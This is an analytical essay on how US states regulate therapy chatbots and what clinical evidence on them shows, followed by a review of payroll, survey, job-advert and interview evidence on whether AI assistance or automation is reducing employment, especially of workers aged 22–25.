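Jacobson objects that outright bans like Illinois's suppress clinical research and leave general chatbots alone. His objection about research applies less to the newer laws, since the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) and the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) both make exceptions for supervised studies, as does Maine's law. His objection about general chatbots still holds. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) reports that many of the laws don't cover chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies don't market as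 therapy, and that some therapy apps have blocked users in states with bans. A developer that makes no medical claims can therefore avoid the rules, including the duty to test such claims.

New Hampshire has not passed a law on these tools, though Howard Pearl, a state senator and farmer, tried to regulate them. He told Valley News that when the tractor replaced the horse, "the farmer was still driving". That is true, but farming came to need far fewer farmers. Similarly, a rule that keeps a professional in charge does not determine how many patients each professional will have.

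### When the alternative is no care

Jacobson's strongest argument for chatbots is that most people who need a therapist don't have one. The United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth. The American Psychological Association's 2025 survey, cited by Valley News, found that nearly half of psychologists had no openings for new patients and more than a third took no insurance. Almost 75% of the people who received Therabot were getting no other treatment. Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Star (2025) that for people without human connection, a bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all".

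For these people a waiting list is the right comparison, and the Therabot trial is good evidence that a monitored chatbot helps more than waiting. Such a chatbot would also take no patients from therapists who are fully booked. But about 60% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and all of them had answered an advertisement, so they may not resemble the people with the least access to care. The benefit may not last either. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a finding that chatbots' effects on depression and anxiety had largely disappeared by three months, and reports that only 16% of interventions using language models had been rigorously tested for efficacy.

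"No care" is also becoming a less accurate description of the alternative to a therapy chatbot. *Chatbot Safety* (MindSite News, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of people with a self-reported mental disorder had turned to a chatbot, and reports that many people in therapy use one too. A therapy chatbot now has to do better than ChatGPT, which these people can already use for free on their phones. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot designed to compare the two, but with 185 people in three groups it could detect only a fairly large difference.

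Candido takes emergency calls but deliberately doesn't answer patients' questions at all hours, because he thinks a helper who is always there can make people dependent. Heinz acknowledges the risk and says some Therabot users were disappointed when the trial ended. It would take a longer trial to find out whether they coped better or worse afterwards than people who had finished a course with a therapist.

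A shortage of care also can't justify replacing care that exists. NEDA's callers had a staffed helpline, so the chatbot should be compared with the people who answered it. A chatbot can instead support people while they wait for a person. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested one that gives a single session to people waiting for eating disorder treatment. The chatbot follows fixed rules, so it can't improvise diet tips, and its users keep their place in the queue.

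Someone must also decide who is responsible for a chatbot that people use without a clinician. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* compares such use to buying medicine over the counter, where regulators check the maker's claims but no clinician follows the patient. This arrangement works for a mild headache remedy because a pharmacist or doctor is usually available if the remedy fails. For a chatbot user in a crisis, the equivalent is a crisis line with enough staff, and every user the chatbot sends there adds to their work.

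## What employment records show about assisted and automated work

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in early 2025, sorts real uses of AI in a similar way to Illinois lawmakers, who had to decide which uses help a therapist and which replace one. Anthropic's researchers sample anonymised conversations with Claude, then have Claude match each one to a task in the US government's catalogue of occupations and label how the user was working.

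Two of the labels count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a feedback loop, the user only sends the result back for changes, such as making an email more casual. This differs only slightly from working through a task in several rounds, which counts as augmentation, and a language model classifies the conversations.

Anthropic (2026) gives the shares for its chat site. A few per cent of conversations fit neither category.

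| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

### Why the share depends on the count

The 52% is a share of conversations. Another paper, which counted task-level patterns in the same index, put augmentation at 78.7%. To see how the two figures can differ so much, suppose people use a chatbot for ten tasks. Fixing software accounts for 600 of 1,000 conversations, and 30% of those 600 are augmentation. The other nine tasks share the remaining 400, and augmentation makes up 80% of the conversations for each task. Half of all conversations are then augmentation, but the average across tasks is 75%.

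Use was also concentrated in a few tasks, with ten of more than 3,000 making up 24% of conversations in November 2025 and correcting software errors alone making up 6%. A count by task gives rare and common uses equal weight, so it describes the range of uses better than the amount of use. Neither this count nor a count of conversations is weighted by hours of work or by the number of people in an occupation, and forecasting jobs would require those weights.

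How much people direct the AI also varies by product. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares people writing blog posts in the company's chat products and in its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session contained a single human instruction.

Businesses automate much more than chat users do. Many build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, and in September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of that use as automation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the automated share had fallen sharply by February 2026, and attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic classifies workflows. Meanwhile, augmentation on the chat site rose slightly to 53%. The 77% figure is over a year old and probably too high now, but the newest edition, from June 2026, gives no overall split in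 its main text to replace it.

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) summed up the January edition as showing that AI was changing "how people work, not if people work". Chat logs can't support the second half of that claim, because they include only people who are still using the tool. The survey in the June edition has the same gap, since it covered some 9,700 Claude users. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

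### Young workers on American payrolls

Payroll records show when a job disappears, even if nobody was dismissed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They kept only firms that appeared in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a client joining ADP would not be mistaken for new hiring. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task, and split them into five groups.

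Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Workers over 25 had no comparable gap.

An earlier version of the study, using data up to September 2025, reported a 16% relative decline, and the version before that reported 13%. For those estimates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and month, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm. The 19% figure compares totals instead. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months. The within-firm estimates still suggest a decline, but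 their precision varies, and they changed more than the comparisons of totals when the researchers improved their data.

Total employment in the sample grew by 6% over the period, and by 4% in the most exposed group. That growth is compatible with a large loss of jobs among workers aged 22–25, who are under a tenth of the sample. Of these workers, 57% were in the two most exposed groups, so an 11% fall there removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs. A loss of this size would barely change the unemployment rate, especially if some of the young people took other work. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no material rise in American unemployment from AI, although the company's chief executive has warned of rates of 10–20%.

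Employment in occupations exposed to AI fell because firms hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Mass dismissals would have raised departures. Base pay hardly diverged between exposed and other occupations, but the records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares.

### Assisted and automated occupations

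Brynjolfsson and colleagues also came closer than anyone else to testing whether assisted jobs survive. For each occupation, they took three measures from the Economic Index: how much people use Claude for its tasks, how much of that use is automation, and how much is augmentation. They estimated how each measure related to employment growth, holding the other two constant. The table gives the change in employment associated with an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in each measure.

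| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% (could be chance) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% (could be chance) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% (could be chance) | +1.5% (borderline) |

Automation is associated with a marked loss of employment for the youngest workers, and the loss shrinks with age. Augmentation is associated with a small gain for people over 40 and no detectable gain for the young. The pattern was much the same when the researchers used newer editions of the index. The researchers suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate brings, and makes knowledge gained by experience more useful. Occupations that rely on experience did grow faster for older workers, even after the researchers adjusted for education.

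The revised study calls augmentation "complementary usage", but the test was meant to settle whether augmentation complements workers. A person can work closely with a tool in a job that employers want less of. The ranking is also crude at the bottom, where occupations had almost no Claude use of any kind, so part of the comparison is between occupations that use AI and those that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results after dropping the occupations with little use.

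### What else could explain the gap

Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, who may have struggled in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 points to 9. In their other sample it fell from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. They argue that the adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is best at what formal education teaches. If so, the true figure lies at an unknown point between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

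Part of the fall is the reversal of a pandemic boom. Young workers in exposed jobs gained 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost 30. About 13 of those points undo the boom, and the other 17 put these workers below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. If the fall were only a reversal of the boom, it should have ended in late 2022, when the gap had returned to its 2018–2019 level.

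Interest rates are another possible cause, because they began to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the 18-point gap almost unchanged. However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work. The economists Lambert and Schindler attribute much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result in the ADP data. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used other data, from online career profiles and job adverts.

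The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients are typical. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where employment of young workers in exposed jobs grew faster in the government survey and slower at ADP's clients. Some of the missing young workers may have found similar jobs with employers that ADP doesn't cover.

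### Past recessions and Danish records

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public American data. They compared the ratio of exposed to other jobs among young workers with the same ratio among older workers. The young workers' ratio fell about 16% relative to the older workers' in records that cover private employment by industry and state, and about 12% in the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey. But when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the fall in the household survey shrank to 2%, which could easily be chance.

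Meng and Chen then applied the same classification of industries to earlier downturns. The relative fall was about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around that of 2008–09, before AI chatbots could have been a cause, so the pattern does not by itself show an effect of AI. One difference is that exposed employment fell for both age groups in the earlier downturns, while the recent estimate for older workers is slightly positive. Meng and Chen conclude that the cause of the recent fall is still an open question.

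Other American studies also conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites one that links AI exposure to rising employment in whole sectors, and another that finds exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers straight after ChatGPT's release, though part of that fall may have begun earlier. Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) measured exposure by how people actually use Claude. According to TechInformed, it found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25.

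The best-known contrary evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of every job. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. It compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their time, which may explain the lack of effect. Meng and Chen report that the 2026 version finds no decline in early-career jobs that was specific to workplaces that adopted AI.

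The Danish study uses surveys to identify who uses AI, while the ADP study can only infer this from occupation. But the Danish design would miss a slowdown that affects adopters and non-adopters alike, for example if both delay hiring because they expect better tools. The surveys also predate the agents that now carry out whole tasks. The Danish result is therefore strong evidence that chatbots did not reduce their users' pay or hours in 2023 and 2024, but it is weak evidence about who will be hired in 2027.

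In firm-level studies, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted generative AI slowed their junior hiring, while Baird and colleagues found that firms that adopted GitHub's Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. In French records of permanent contracts, young people in jobs exposed to AI were hired less often but also lost their contracts less often, much like the pattern in the ADP data.

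### Changes in job adverts

Employers can also keep a job and change its tasks. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million American job adverts sampled from the 188 million posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advert and classify each task by whether AI could substantially shorten it. Average exposure to AI, measured this way, rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

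Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they advertise. For example, if 50 adverts are for copywriters, with 60% of tasks exposed, and 50 are for office managers, with 20%, the average is 40%. If the mix shifts to 40 copywriters and 60 managers, and employers also cut the managers' exposed tasks to 10%, the average falls to 30%. The shift in mix alone would lower the average by 4 points, and the task cuts alone by 5. The remaining point arises because the job that lost exposed tasks also became a larger share of adverts.

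Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the real decline from the third quarter of 2023 onwards to changes in the mix of jobs and 39.5% to rewritten jobs. For senior posts, the mix accounted for 71%, while junior posts changed in both ways. An occupation can therefore keep its name and headcount while AI takes over much of the work its members used to do. Whether that helps them depends on which tasks remain, as it did for the accounting and inventory clerks.

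A job advert doesn't always lead to a hire, though, and AI makes it easier to post one without much intention of filling the job. Exposure also stopped rising before ChatGPT was released, so something else, perhaps the slump in technology hiring, probably contributed to the fall.

### What companies report about their own hiring

Experiments inside firms don't help much with questions about hiring, because a trial can't include workers who were never recruited. The support-centre study, for example, measured the assistant's effect on people the company had already hired. Researchers have to ask managers about hiring or look at a company's own records.

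Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90%.

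Faisal (2026) adds in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that many companies were also cutting contractors, particularly offshore ones, and that a smaller number were hiring more because of AI. Contractors don't appear on a client's payroll, so the ADP study would miss these cuts, as Klarna's headcount did. The researchers chose the companies for variety, and all are Anthropic's customers, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to employers in general.

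Anthropic's own records show a sharper change. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were logging six hours of interactive work for every hour worked by an employee, and that output per person rose as individual employees adopted new tools. Since March 2025, junior technical staff have fallen from nearly 30% to 9% of hires and from about 21% to 14% of headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

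These figures are shares of hires, and Anthropic has been growing fast. If it hired more than three times as many people as before, it could have hired as many juniors as before. Outside researchers also questioned the motives behind the report, since the company was about to sell stock to the public and a workforce run by its own agents is good advertising. Even so, Anthropic builds these tools and can use them without limit, so it is a reasonable place to look for what other employers might do later.

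| Evidence | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll records | Monthly changes by age and occupation | Which firms use AI; contractors |
| Household surveys | Jobs with every kind of employer | Changes in small groups, such as young programmers |
| Danish surveys linked to records | Differences between users and non-users of AI | Effects on the whole labour market |
| Job adverts | Changes in the tasks employers want done | Whether anyone is hired |
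| Trials inside firms | Changes in workers' output | Jobs the firm never creates |
| Interviews with managers | Reasons for hiring less | How common those reasons are |

### Why layoffs attributed to AI are weak evidence

Companies choose how to explain their layoffs. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, and one that worries about its reputation may not mention AI. Salesforce was selling the AI agents that it credited with cutting support jobs. Managers can also be honestly mistaken, as the Commonwealth Bank's were about its voice bot.

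Counting such announcements also misses the effect of AI on hiring. In the ADP data, exposed jobs shrank because employers hired less, and in the interviews only two of 58 companies described an eliminated job. A low count of AI layoffs therefore doesn't show that AI has had little effect on employment, and a high count may mostly reflect a fashion for attributing layoffs to AI. Records that don't depend on the employer's explanation are better evidence. Hyman and colleagues used unemployment insurance claims in California and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so employers may not always adjust mainly by hiring less.

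### Will assisted jobs survive?

Employment records don't show the broad collapse in AI-exposed occupations that the gloomiest predictions described, and employment has held up or grown where people mostly use AI to assist them. But this evidence is a correlation in one payroll sample, and the gains went to workers who were already established. For a 23-year-old, the best estimate of augmentation's effect on employment is close to zero.

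The forecast also depends on people's use of AI staying the same, and that use has been changing. The augmentation share on Claude's chat site shifted by five percentage points in three months. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding tasks were still moving from collaborative chats to automated workflows in business software. A programmer whose job looked assisted in the 2025 data may be in an automated one by the time a study of that data is published.

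AI can also assist one person while putting another's job at risk. Neely describes a company that decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now query the database with AI. An index of conversations would probably record those executives as augmented, and they would agree. Meng and Chen want employers' records of recruitment, replacement and dismissal linked to AI use measured before each decision. Those records would also cover the analysts. Until they exist, the ADP figures are the best early warning available. If the employment shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds lasts, it will lead to a shortage of experienced 35-year-olds in the 2030s in the jobs that AI now seems to help.
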